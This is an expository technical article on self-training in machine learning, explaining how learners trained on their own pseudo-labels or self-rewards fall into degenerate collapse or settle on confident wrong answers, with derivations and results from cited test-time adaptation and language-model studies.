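# Degenerate collapse and stable but wrong fixed points in self-referential learning

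## Two ways a learner that trains on its own outputs can fail

Self-referential learning is machine learning in which the training signal depends on the learner's own outputs. Ordinary supervised training compares a model's answers with answers supplied by someone else. In self-referential learning, the model's own answers replace some or all of the supplied ones. For example, an image classifier labels new photographs and then trains on those labels, or a language model answers a mathematics question many times and is rewarded for the most common answer. The method is attractive because it often works, and because labels are expensive while unlabelled data is nearly free.

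A learner that trains on its own outputs can fail in two ways. In *degenerate collapse*, the output stops depending usefully on the input, so every image gets the same class or every prompt gets the same repeated text. At a *stable wrong fixed point*, the outputs still vary sensibly with the input and agree with one another, but they are wrong, and more training of the same kind does not correct them.

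An invented example shows both failures. A classifier sorts photographs into cats, wolves and huskies. In its labelled training photographs, the wolves mostly stood in snow and the huskies mostly on grass, so it learned to rely heavily on backgrounds. Its operators then apply it to a new, unlabelled collection of house cats, huskies in snow and wolves in summer meadows, and let it keep training on its own labels. This is a form of *test-time adaptation*, which means updating a trained model on unlabelled data that it receives after training. The classifier might end up labelling every photograph "cat", or it might label every wolf "husky" and every husky "wolf".

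### The loop

One turn of the loop has four steps.

1. The classifier, with parameters θₜ, takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each class, say 0.55 wolf, 0.40 husky, 0.05 cat.
2. A rule turns this output into a training target. The simplest rule picks the most probable class, "wolf", and treats it as if it were true. A label of this kind is a *pseudo-label*.
3. The training step changes the parameters to θₜ₊₁ so that the target becomes more probable, for instance by lowering −log p(wolf).
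4. The updated classifier labels the photograph again, now at perhaps 0.60 wolf, and the loop repeats.

If the photograph shows a husky, nothing in these four steps registers the fact.

Language models go through the same loop, with a reward in place of the label. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes one version. The model samples a group of answers to one question, the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and each sample gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

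Other methods skip the label and reward confidence directly, usually measuring it by *entropy*. For a list of probabilities p(k), the entropy is H = −Σ p(k) log p(k). It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it evenly. With three classes and natural logarithms, an even split gives 1.10, while 0.98 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others gives about 0.11. A prediction can be just as concentrated on the wrong class as on the right one, so Yang and colleagues warn against treating low entropy as a probability of being correct unless something else has linked the two.

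That something else would have to be an *external signal*, meaning evidence about correctness that does not depend on the learner's outputs. Examples are a zoologist's label, a program test and a proof checker's result. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They separate intrinsic rewards, which come from the model's own probabilities or samples, from external ones. They see more promise in external rewards for long training runs, because a compiler's checks do not become less reliable as the model changes.

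An external signal can still be imperfect. Yang and colleagues note that a proof checker can certify a proof of the formal statement it receives, but cannot verify that the statement captures the intended theorem. They also distinguish access to tools from the source of the reward, since a model may call a Python interpreter while it reasons but get its score from somewhere else.

### Fixed points, stability and basins

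Write one whole turn of the loop as a function F that takes the current parameters to the next ones, θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ). A *fixed point* is a state that F maps to itself, F(θ\*) = θ\*, so that further training leaves it unchanged. The classifier that gives "cat" probability 1 on every photograph is an example. Its pseudo-labels all read "cat", its predictions already match them, the loss is zero, and there is nothing left to change. (Real classifiers only approach probability 1, so in practice training creeps towards such a state and never quite arrives.)

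A fixed point is *stable* if training undoes a small disturbance. Suppose a small change to the parameters lowers the probability of "cat" on the wolf photographs to 0.9. The pseudo-label is still "cat", so the next updates push the probability back up.

Not every fixed point is stable. The cleanest illustration comes from Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, who follow the probabilities of the possible answers to a single question while training rewards each answer by the chance that another sample agrees with it. In one standard form of the update, and with nothing added to keep the answers varied, each probability then changes at the rate

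p(k) · (p(k) − S), where S = Σ p(j)².

A model shown a husky in the snow might assign 0.55 to "wolf", 0.40 to "husky" and 0.05 to "cat". S, the sum of the squared probabilities, is then 0.465. "Wolf" is above S and grows, while the other two are below it and shrink. The most probable label always stays ahead, because the logarithm of the ratio between any two probabilities changes at a rate equal to their difference. An even split is also a fixed point, since all three probabilities then equal S, but it is unstable. At 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the largest probability already starts to grow.

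The *basin of attraction* of a fixed point is the set of starting states from which training ends there. In this system, the basin of "wolf" is every starting state in which "wolf" leads, however narrowly. This holds whether or not the animal is a wolf, because the equation has no term for the true animal.

Basins depend on the training rule as well as on the starting point. Hwang and Hwang add a term that pulls the probabilities towards an even split. For three possible answers, their formulas for how strong this term must be give two thresholds, 1/3 and 3/8. Below 1/3, only states with one dominant answer are stable, and almost every start leads to the answer that was most probable at the beginning. Above 3/8, every start ends in the even split. Between the two thresholds, both kinds of state are stable, and which one the learner reaches depends on where it starts. The added term doesn't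 make the correct answer more likely to win, because it treats all answers alike and preserves their order.

These results apply to a single question whose probabilities can be adjusted freely. A real classifier uses the same parameters for all photographs, so an update on one husky photograph also changes its predictions for the others. The same terms still apply to a real classifier, but the calculation for one photograph is a poor guide to where the predictions for the whole collection will end up.

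### Two questions about an end state

Once training no longer changes the learner, we can ask whether its output still depends sensibly on the input and whether that output is correct. The two answers are independent to a surprising degree.

*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026), which studies test-time adaptation of models that match images with text, provides a convenient measure of how much predictions depend on the input. The measure is the entropy of the average prediction over a batch of images minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which equals the mutual information between image and predicted class. It is zero when every image gets the same prediction and high when the individual predictions are confident and differ from one another. For a batch with equal numbers of cats, wolves and huskies, and a classifier that is fully confident throughout, the three end states compare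 as follows.

| End state | Labels given to cat, wolf, husky | Average entropy per photograph | Entropy of the average prediction | Mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate collapse | cat, cat, cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Stable wrong fixed point | cat, husky, wolf | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1/3 |
| Good outcome | cat, wolf, husky | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1 |

The two failures have exactly the same accuracy, so someone with the correct labels would see at once that something had gone badly wrong, but would need to look at the individual labels to tell which failure it was. Without the correct labels, the last column is unavailable, and in every other column the swapped classifier matches the good one exactly.

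Mutual information is only a rough measure of whether an output "depends sensibly" on the input. A classifier that assigned classes by the last digit of the file name could also score 1.10, even though that dependence isn't sensible. The measure can rule out a constant output, which is most of what we need to know about dependence.

A constant output can be correct, as when a camera films only cats and the model labels every frame "cat". Identical labels are therefore strong evidence of degenerate collapse only where there is reason to think that the inputs differ. Kang and Guo face a milder form of this problem when they look for a target class distribution to steer a model towards, because the average prediction mixes the real make-up of the image stream with the model's bias, and the model's own probabilities do not separate the two.

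Degenerate collapse differs from a stable but wrong fixed point in whether the outputs still depend on the inputs. Stability does not distinguish the two failures, since collapsed, swapped and correct classifiers can all be stable. The all-"cat" classifier sits at a fixed point that survives disturbance, and so does the swapped classifier. If its probability of "husky" for wolves is lowered to 0.9, training on the pseudo-label "husky" raises it again. For entropy minimization, which trains a model to make its own predictions more confident, Kang and Guo prove that in the extreme case where a model's predictions for all images coincide, every optimum of the objective puts all the probability on one class.

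Real end states seldom show either failure in full. A classifier may stop predicting one of its three classes, or swap the labels for wolves and huskies only in pictures with snow. The two questions still apply in such cases, but the answers are "partly".

He and colleagues trained a language model on single mathematics problems and classified its answers as true or false and as certain or uncertain. This is sensible for one problem at a time, but it cannot reveal degenerate collapse, which exists only across inputs. The classifier that labels everything "cat" would be rated "true, certain" if it were shown only a cat.

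### Early history

Researchers have studied machines that teach themselves for about as long as they have studied pattern recognition. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a device that had to detect an unknown, fixed pattern occurring at random times. With a teacher to confirm each detection, the device converged with probability one to the matched filter, the optimal detector for that pattern. Scudder then removed the teacher and fed the machine's own decisions back to it, a scheme later called decision-directed learning. The machine no longer converged to the matched filter, but he concluded that it performed almost as well in any practical case.

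The first result in the field already describes a learner that settles on a slightly wrong answer, though the error hardly mattered for Scudder's problem. Self-training then had a long record of success when labels were scarce. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) traces that record back to Scudder and contrasts it with recent cases in which the same recursion fails badly.

Half a century after Scudder, *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) used the name *confirmation bias* for the more serious version of the error. A network that fits its own incorrect pseudo-labels grows more confident in the mistakes and tends to resist later change. The researchers used separate devices against the two failures. One term in the loss compared the average prediction with an even distribution over the classes, which discouraged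 the network from assigning every image to a single class. They found that this term was not enough.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network trained on 500 labelled images and left the rest unlabelled. With the term that discourages single-class prediction, the error on held-out images was still 52.44%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reduced it to 32.10%. Putting at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100 reduced it to 35.08% without mixup and 13.68% with it.

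They report that only the run with both measures converged, so the 52.44% is not a clean measurement of a wrong fixed point. The direction of the result is still informative, because preventing a constant output left most of the error in place, and one of the two measures that reduced it was a steady supply of correct labels, which is an external signal.

### Two meanings of "collapse"

Researchers use "collapse" for several different things. Kang and Guo mean that predictions across many images concentrate in a few classes. Hwang and Hwang mean that the answers to one question concentrate on a single answer. In their experiments on mathematics problems, they count a problem as collapsed once at least 95% of the samples that contain an answer give the same one.

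By that criterion, a perfect classifier has collapsed on every photograph, since it always gives the same photograph the same label. Hwang and Hwang worry about this kind of concentration with good reason, because once the right answer has vanished from the samples, no later check can pick it out. But concentration can also be useful. The bonus for rare answers that they tested kept more correct answers among the samples but lowered the accuracy of a single sample.

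Other papers add to the confusion over terms. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "incorrect mode collapse" to mean concentration on a wrong answer. He et al. use "model collapse" broadly for the eventual decline of a model trained with intrinsic rewards, whether its answers become extremely short, repetitive or just less accurate.

Researchers who study models retrained on generated data use "collapse" even less consistently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions, some of them in conflict. They describe one image generator whose error score doubled by the fifth round of retraining and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse, while another took the same figure as evidence that collapse had not happened.

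From here on, "collapse" by itself means degenerate collapse, where a model gives the same output, or nearly the same output, for all inputs. *Commitment* means that a model's answers to one question concentrate on a single answer, right or wrong, even if the paper under discussion calls this collapse. "Model collapse" keeps its usual meaning from work on retraining with generated data. For example, the classifier that swaps wolves and huskies has committed on every photograph but has not collapsed.

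## How self-training collapses into constant or repetitive output

Researchers understand degenerate collapse best for entropy minimization. In test-time adaptation, the model takes a batch of B unlabelled images, computes the entropy of each prediction pᵢ, and changes its parameters to lower the average,

L = (1/B) Σ H(pᵢ).

Fog, noise or a different camera usually makes a classifier less confident as well as less accurate, so restoring its confidence may restore some of its accuracy, and often does.

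The standard version, a 2020 method called Tent, trains only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalization layers. A normalization layer standardizes each feature to z, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and then outputs γz + β, where γ is the scale and β the shift. These are a small fraction of the network's parameters, but changing them can be enough to make the output the same for every image. If the last normalization layer feeds straight into the classifier and training drives its scales to zero, the classifier receives only β, whatever the image. Moving β towards one class then makes the constant prediction arbitrarily confident.

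### Why a constant prediction minimizes the loss

The classifier that gives "cat" probability 1 on every photograph has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. But the fully confident swapped and correct classifiers from the previous section do too, so the loss alone can't explain why training so often ends with a single class. The rest of the explanation has to come from the starting state and how an update on one image changes the predictions for others.

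Kang and Guo supply part of it with a short inequality. The entropy of a prediction is the average of −log p(k) over the classes, weighted by p(k). None of these terms is smaller than −log of the largest probability, so their average isn't either, and the largest probability must be at least exp(−H). Averaging over the batch preserves the inequality, because exp(−x) is a convex function. If every image in the batch ranks the same class k\* first, the mean probability of that class satisfies

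p̄(k\*) ≥ exp(−L).

When the same class is the most probable one for every image in a batch, an average entropy of 0.1 means that class has a mean probability of at least 0.90, and an average entropy of 0.01 means at least 0.99. Lowering the entropy then amounts to concentrating the batch on that class. This doesn't hold when the most probable class differs between images. If a model confidently classifies some images as cats and others as huskies, the average entropy can be very low without any class dominating the batch.

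Kang and Guo also prove a lemma about how the leader gains ground. A classifier turns a score for each class, called a logit, into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers the entropy changes the logit of class k in proportion to

p(k) · (log p(k) + H),

and this quantity is always largest for the leading class. The photograph from the previous section, with 0.55 on "wolf", 0.40 on "husky" and 0.05 on "cat", has an entropy of 0.845. The three changes are then +0.136 for "wolf", −0.028 for "husky" and −0.108 for "cat". A step of size 1 would raise the ratio of "wolf" to "husky" from about 1.38 to 1.62. The leader's margin over every other class widens, so the same class still leads at the next step.

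The lemma describes only a step on the logits of one image. If each image's logits could move separately, a photograph that leaned towards "husky" would become more confidently "husky", and a varied batch would stay varied. The predictions could be wrong, but they wouldn't merge. However, Tent changes parameters that all images share, and the lemma doesn't cover that case.

### How a biased start becomes a single class

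Kang and Guo look to the features of vision-language models such as CLIP to explain why different images get the same top-ranked class. These models represent images and class names as directions in the same space and choose the class whose direction is closest to the image's. Corrupting the images makes their directions more alike. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, raises the average cosine similarity between image features from 0.79 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical directions. Kang and Guo prove that if the features are close enough to one common direction, the model ranks the same class first for every image.

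Real models, however, don't start out ranking the same class first for every image. A model that did would score 10% on ten equally common classes, but the main CLIP model in the experiments classifies 43.7% of images correctly before adaptation, on the corruptions where Tent later collapses. The theorems therefore describe only the last stage of the collapse, after all the images have the same top-ranked class. The evidence for the earlier stage, when the model is only partly biased towards some classes, is experimental.

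*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) compares the true share of a class with the share that a network predicted before and after entropy minimization. One network learned to detect tumours in tissue images from one hospital and then adapted to images from two others. Another learned to sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 classes and then adapted to photographs with added noise or fog.

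| New images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Photographs, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Photographs, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Fog looks somewhat like the steam around a geyser, so the network already classified a quarter of the foggy photographs as geysers before adaptation began. Entropy minimization then pushed its other predictions toward the same label.

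Nielen and colleagues explain this process using the geometry of the features. The final classifier stays frozen, so the boundaries between the classes don't move. A change of hospital or weather shifts the images' features, and some of them cross a boundary into the wrong class. Images with similar features receive similar gradients, so training moves them as a group. If most of a mixed group lies on the "normal" side, the update pulls the remaining tumour images towards "normal" too. This makes the model more biased, so the next update pulls harder.

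They call this bias the root cause of collapse, and they found that adaptation became more stable when they gave less weight to over-predicted classes, which supports a causal role. But the table also shows that entropy minimization doesn't always amplify the bias. At hospital 4, the network began by predicting 13 percentage points too few tumours, and entropy minimization removed most of that error. At hospital 5, it began 35 points short and stopped predicting tumours entirely. It looks as if the two starting states lay in different basins of attraction, one leading to a useful classifier and the other to a constant output. Four chosen cases aren't enough to locate the boundary between them, and the images from the two hospitals may differ in more than the size of the initial bias.

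The pattern also appears in vision-language models. Kang and Guo ran Tent on seven such models and counted a run as collapsed when the model assigned more than half the images to the same class. Six of the seven collapsed on some corruptions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. On those corruptions, the most frequently predicted class made up 61% to 96% of predictions, depending on the model, although only 10% of the images belonged to it.

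### Why accuracy can rise first

Entropy minimization often improves a model before ruining it, which makes it harder to reject than a method that fails from the first update. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-dimensional example that shows both the improvement and the collapse.

Press and colleagues use points from two classes, centred at −1 and +1 on the horizontal axis. They first train a tiny classifier, with a normalization layer and a linear layer, on labelled points. They then rotate the points a little and add noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. The classifier adapts to these new points by entropy minimization for 60,000 steps, changing only its two scale parameters.

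Accuracy rises and levels off when noise is moderate, but rises and then falls when noise is much stronger. This happens because predictions become more confident farther from the decision boundary. Strong noise spreads the points widely in one direction, so a boundary that splits them by their noise is far from most of them. Its predictions are very confident but carry little information about the class. Before reaching that boundary, training passes through others that fit the rotated points better than the original did, so accuracy improves at first, but the loss does not indicate when to stop.

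Press and colleagues call a model collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation, which is a wider definition than the one used here. Their toy classifier can't give a constant output because it has no shift or bias term and its data are symmetric about the origin, so half the points always fall on each side of the boundary. It ends with confident, evenly divided predictions of low accuracy, which is closer to a stable wrong fixed point than to degenerate collapse. The example explains the rise and fall in accuracy, but a constant output requires something this classifier lacks, such as the shift parameters that Tent changes in full-sized networks.

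In those networks the improvement can be brief. Press and colleagues tested ETA, a variant of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive predictions, on one type of image corruption at a time. Its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. They also ran Tent on streams of 7.5 million images whose corruptions changed gradually. On the easiest streams, the network averaged 3.9% accuracy with Tent and 34.1% without adaptation.

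Self-training doesn't always collapse. Tent remained stable even after a stream of 100 million corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Kang and Guo saw collapse on the same kind of images with CLIP, so the outcome depends on the model as well as on the data and the loss.

### Short answers and repeated text

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which gives it more ways to become confident without becoming correct. He et al. compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each reward, tuning the training settings separately each time. The table uses *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

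| Reward | How it scores an answer | Main change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of its tokens | Answers became very short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of its tokens | Text became repetitive |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the next-token predictions | Text became repetitive |
| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence between an even distribution and the next-token predictions | Accuracy declined slowly |
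| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer matches the most frequent one, otherwise 0 | Accuracy declined slowly |

Answers get shorter because each added token lowers the probability of the whole answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.35, and a 100-token answer has one of about 0.00003. Leaving out the reasoning therefore raises the reward enormously, whether or not the answer is right.

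He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probability over the length of the answer would probably reduce this bias. The trajectory-level entropy reward in their own comparison is such an average, and the comparison shows what may happen instead. If a model writes 20 tokens of reasoning, each with a probability of 0.6, the average log-probability is −0.51. If it then adds 180 tokens of a phrase it has already repeated several times, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.06. The padding adds nothing to the solution but improves the score more than any plausible improvement in the reasoning would.

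Majority voting avoids these two shortcuts because it compares only the final answers. Self-certainty is still open to them because it also averages over tokens, but He and colleagues judge it less aggressive than rewarding probability directly. Neither reward caused a collapse within one pass through the training problems. When the researchers combined the settings that had best stabilized training and trained for longer, performance still broke down after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

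The ranking may not hold elsewhere. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems per run, in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With self-certainty, performance collapsed in every setting, while majority voting helped the models with extra mathematical pretraining. The two groups used different models, data and lengths of training, any of which could explain the disagreement.

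Degenerate collapse in the strict sense is clearest when a model gives every question the same final answer. Repeated text is a less clear case. Very short answers aren't necessarily collapse, because if a model writes "12" to one question and "35" to another, with no working, its answers still depend on the question.

### One answer for every question

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case under majority-vote reward. The researchers trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition-style problems. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.

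For the first few hundred steps, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did when the correct answers were used as the reward. It peaked somewhere between steps 400 and 600, at roughly double the original model's accuracy. Then the self-assigned reward jumped. At the same time, the KL divergence between the trained model and the original rose sharply, and test accuracy fell. By step 1,200 the model was answering every problem with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the final answer "1".

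This model earned the maximum reward. If all 32 solutions to a problem end in "1", then "1" is the most frequent answer and every solution earns the full reward. A model that solved every problem correctly every time would earn the same reward. Majority voting therefore has the same weakness as entropy minimization, because both a useful model and a useless one can reach the optimum.

The constant answer is also stable. The training algorithm compares the reward of each solution with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. When all of them end in "1", the difference is zero and the reward no longer changes the model. If one solution ends in "7", it gets a reward of 0 while the others get 1, so the next update makes "7" less likely. Shafayat and colleagues included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but its weight was only 0.001 and it did not prevent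 the collapse in this run.

None of this explains why the model settled on one answer for all problems instead of a separate answer for each. A theorem by He and colleagues shows that, under certain conditions, majority-vote training concentrates the model's output for each problem on its initial majority answer, but the theorem treats problems one at a time. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that the model settled on a single answer because it kept receiving new problems. When a model is trained to give consistent answers to thousands of unfamiliar problems, learning to always answer "1" may be easier than learning to solve them all consistently, especially if the problems are hard.

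A smaller experiment of theirs fits this idea. They trained the model directly on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, again without the correct answers. For nearly every problem, the model soon settled on one answer, and the reward stopped changing. Accuracy stayed high, so the answers must still have differed from problem to problem. In the terms used here, the model had committed without collapsing. With only 30 problems, it could learn a consistent answer to each one separately. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of problems from the effect of their content, and this explanation remains a conjecture.

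Rahman and colleagues found a similar collapse outside mathematics. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority voting, its performance improved at first but fell after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output.

### Signs that need no labels

Average accuracy can hide a collapse to constant output, even from someone who has the correct labels. When Kang and Guo ran Tent with CLIP on noisy CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 24.0%. But average accuracy over all 15 types of corruption rose from 61.2% to 62.0%, because adaptation helped with blur, weather and digital distortions. The same thing happened on their two other benchmarks, which have 100 and 1,000 classes.

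A short test can be misleading in the same way. On a stream of 750,000 images, Press and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 43.8% for ETA, against 18.0% without adaptation. On their longer streams of medium difficulty, ETA averaged 1.1%, against 17.3% without adaptation.

The most direct way to detect such a collapse is to look at the model's outputs. A *label-free monitor* is a check that uses only inputs and model outputs, without known correct answers. For a classifier, an obvious choice is the share of predictions that go to the most frequent class, which would have revealed the geyser predictions at once. The right threshold depends on the task. Kang and Guo's limit of one half works for ten classes or a thousand, but with two classes the more frequent one always has at least half the predictions. At hospital 5, the network labelled 85% of the tissue images "normal" before adaptation,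 which was a warning only to someone who had reason to expect more tumours. Nielen and colleagues worry that failures of this kind could go unnoticed in clinics.

Measurements inside the network are less dependable signs of collapse. In Kang and Guo's experiments, the similarity between image features rose from 0.70 to 0.93 when the EVA-CLIP model collapsed, which would be a clear signal. In the main CLIP model, it rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, even though 80% of predictions went to a single class. Press and colleagues found that the adapted parameters grow steadily under entropy minimization, but the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed.

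In the main language-model run by Shafayat and colleagues, the visible sign of collapse was a simultaneous jump in reward and KL divergence. High reward alone is not a reliable sign. When they trained the same model on the easiest third of the problems, the reward soon settled at about 0.9, yet test accuracy held up through three passes. Token entropy can also mislead, since it falls when a model repeats itself but was very high in the incoherent text that came before the answer "1". Answer length and the amount of repeated text reveal some failures. Checking whether unrelated questions get the same final answer reveals others, and would have taken only a handful of problems in the collapsed model.

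## How self-training settles on a confident wrong answer

Majority-vote training can produce a model that gives a different wrong answer to each question, and a check for repeated answers would not detect this failure. We can calculate how it happens for a single question. The standard setting is test-time reinforcement learning, the method of *TTRL* (2025), in which a language model trains on the test questions without their answers.

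### One training step

Suppose the correct answer to a counting problem is 72, but the model often counts two orderings as one and answers 36. A training step then goes as follows.

1. The model writes 64 solutions. Of these, 26 end in 36, 22 end in 72, and 16 end in various other numbers.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one, 36, as the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution that ends in 36 gets a reward of 1. All others get 0, so the average reward is 26/64, or about 0.41.
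4. The update compares each solution with this average. Solutions that end in 36 beat it by 0.59 and become more probable. The rest fall short by 0.41 and become less probable.
5. The next time the question comes up, the updated model writes 64 new solutions and holds a new vote.

The update pushes the 22 correct solutions down exactly as hard as the 16 scattered ones.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a vote like this can go wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a less probable answer. More samples fix only the second problem. In the example, if the model's underlying probabilities are 0.40 for 36 and 0.35 for 72, the correct answer, then 72 still gets more votes than 36 about 30% of the time with 64 samples, but only about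 3% of the time with 1,024. Taking more samples therefore makes things worse here, because the correct answer is rewarded only when it wins the vote by chance. Wang and colleagues designed their method to address sampling error, because it is generally impossible to identify when the most probable answer is wrong without external supervision.

### How the leading answer takes over

He et al. derive how repeated votes change the probabilities. They start from a standard reinforcement learning objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the model's current behavior.

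Write π(y) for the current probability of a solution y, and r(y) for its reward. At the best new distribution, moving a little probability from one solution to another can't improve the objective. This means that r(y) − β log(π_new(y)/π(y)) has the same value for every solution, and solving for the new probability gives

π_new(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The reward is either 1 or 0. Before rescaling, then, every solution with the majority answer gains a factor of e^(1/β), and every other solution keeps its old weight. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its odds become

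p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p).

Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same constant, whatever that answer is. With β = 1, the constant is about 2.72, and the counting problem develops as follows.

| Full steps | 36 (wrong) | 72 (correct) | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
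| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The correct answer, 72, appeared in about 22 of every 64 solutions at the start, but in only about one of every 64 after four steps. If the model had started with a probability of 0.40 on 72 and 0.35 on 36, then 36 would have declined in the same way and the training would have succeeded.

Majority voting makes the runner-up, 72, less likely from the first step, whereas the agreement reward that Hwang and Hwang analysed would at first have made it more likely, along with 36. Under that reward, an answer becomes more likely when its probability exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers, which is at most 0.345 here.

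The derivation measures the KL divergence from the current model, which changes at every step. If the penalty were measured from the original model, the odds of the wrong answer could grow by a factor of only e^(1/β) over all of training. With β = 1, the wrong answer's probability would stop at 0.64 and the correct answer would keep 0.21. A strong enough penalty would stop the model from putting all its probability on the wrong answer, though that answer would still be the most likely. In practice the penalty is weak or absent. The weight of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used would let the odds grow by a factor of e^1000.

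### What the theorem assumes

Real training moves only part of the way to the optimum before the next vote. He and colleagues prove that the outcome is the same. The probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1, and the gap shrinks geometrically. Their theorem has two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update raises the probability of that answer.

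The second assumption is slightly too weak as stated, because a probability can rise at every update and still level off at 0.6. The proof uses a stronger version, in which every update moves at least a fixed fraction of the way to the full step. With β = 1 and full steps, each update eventually shrinks the remaining gap to about 37% of its previous size. With steps that cover a tenth of the distance, each update shrinks it to about 94%, so convergence is slower but reaches the same limit.

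By the theorem, solutions that reach the majority answer also keep their original proportions relative to one another. A model that settles on 36 therefore ends up writing only the mistaken solutions that led to 36 before, in the same mixture, and if they looked reasonable at the start, they still do.

He and colleagues checked the prediction on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per vote. On each problem, the answer that led at the start stayed ahead throughout. These answers began with 6.6% to 15.1% of the probability and reached 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps. An answer can therefore take over from far below a majority if it starts ahead of the others.

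That test favors the first assumption because it uses large samples, which rarely pick the wrong leader, while the same researchers usually train with samples of 8. There is also evidence that the leading answer can change during training. If every question converged to its initial majority answer, the trained model could never be more accurate on those questions than the original model's majority vote. *TTRL* reports that training can exceed this limit, which suggests that on some questions a correct answer overtook a wrong one. Presumably a wrong answer can also overtake a correct one.

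### Questions trained one at a time

In a broader test, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 randomly chosen problems from MATH-500, a standard problem set, for 100 passes. They rewarded a solution's average log-probability instead of using votes, so the runs test the general claim that self-rewards sharpen existing preferences, not the theorem itself. The researchers tracked the model's greedy answer, which it gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

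In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed right or wrong, and the model became more certain of it. The answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

The three changes are less of an exception than they seem. In both runs that ended well, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct from early on, even while the greedy answer was wrong, and training brought the greedy answer into line with it. In the run that ended badly, the highest-scoring sample alternated between right and wrong. None of the 25 runs settled on a correct answer that the model's own scoring ranked below a wrong one.

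### Thirty-two wrong majorities

The clearest experimental case of a stable wrong fixed point is a training run that He and colleagues designed to fail. They sampled 64 solutions to each of about 17,000 competition-style problems and looked for those where the most frequent answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained their small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 32 of these with majority-vote reward.

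Training used only 8 samples per vote, so a pseudo-label could still be correct by chance. This happened for one or two of the 32 problems in a few early steps, but after about 100 steps no pseudo-label was ever correct again. Agreement among the samples kept rising and then levelled off. Long runs usually break down after this, and accuracy on other problems falls, but this run did not. Accuracy on two separate mathematics competitions even improved, because updates towards wrong answers on some questions can still help on others.

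This fits the definition closely. The answers were wrong, the samples agreed with one another, and training did not correct the errors. The outputs must also have kept depending on the questions, since a model that gave every question the same answer could not have improved on the competitions. The small votes also mildly tested stability, because each was a fresh random draw that might have favoured a different answer. The early correct pseudo-labels show that some did, but the model still returned to the wrong answers.

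The experiment still tested only small disturbances. Nobody pushed the model hard towards the correct answers and then checked whether it returned to the wrong ones, so there is little evidence of how far the basin of attraction extends. The experiment also covered only one small model and 32 problems, chosen because the model was confidently wrong on them.

### End point or stage

Such states may not last. When the same researchers trained on all 17,000 problems, performance eventually broke down, and the 32-problem run may have been too short to reach that point.

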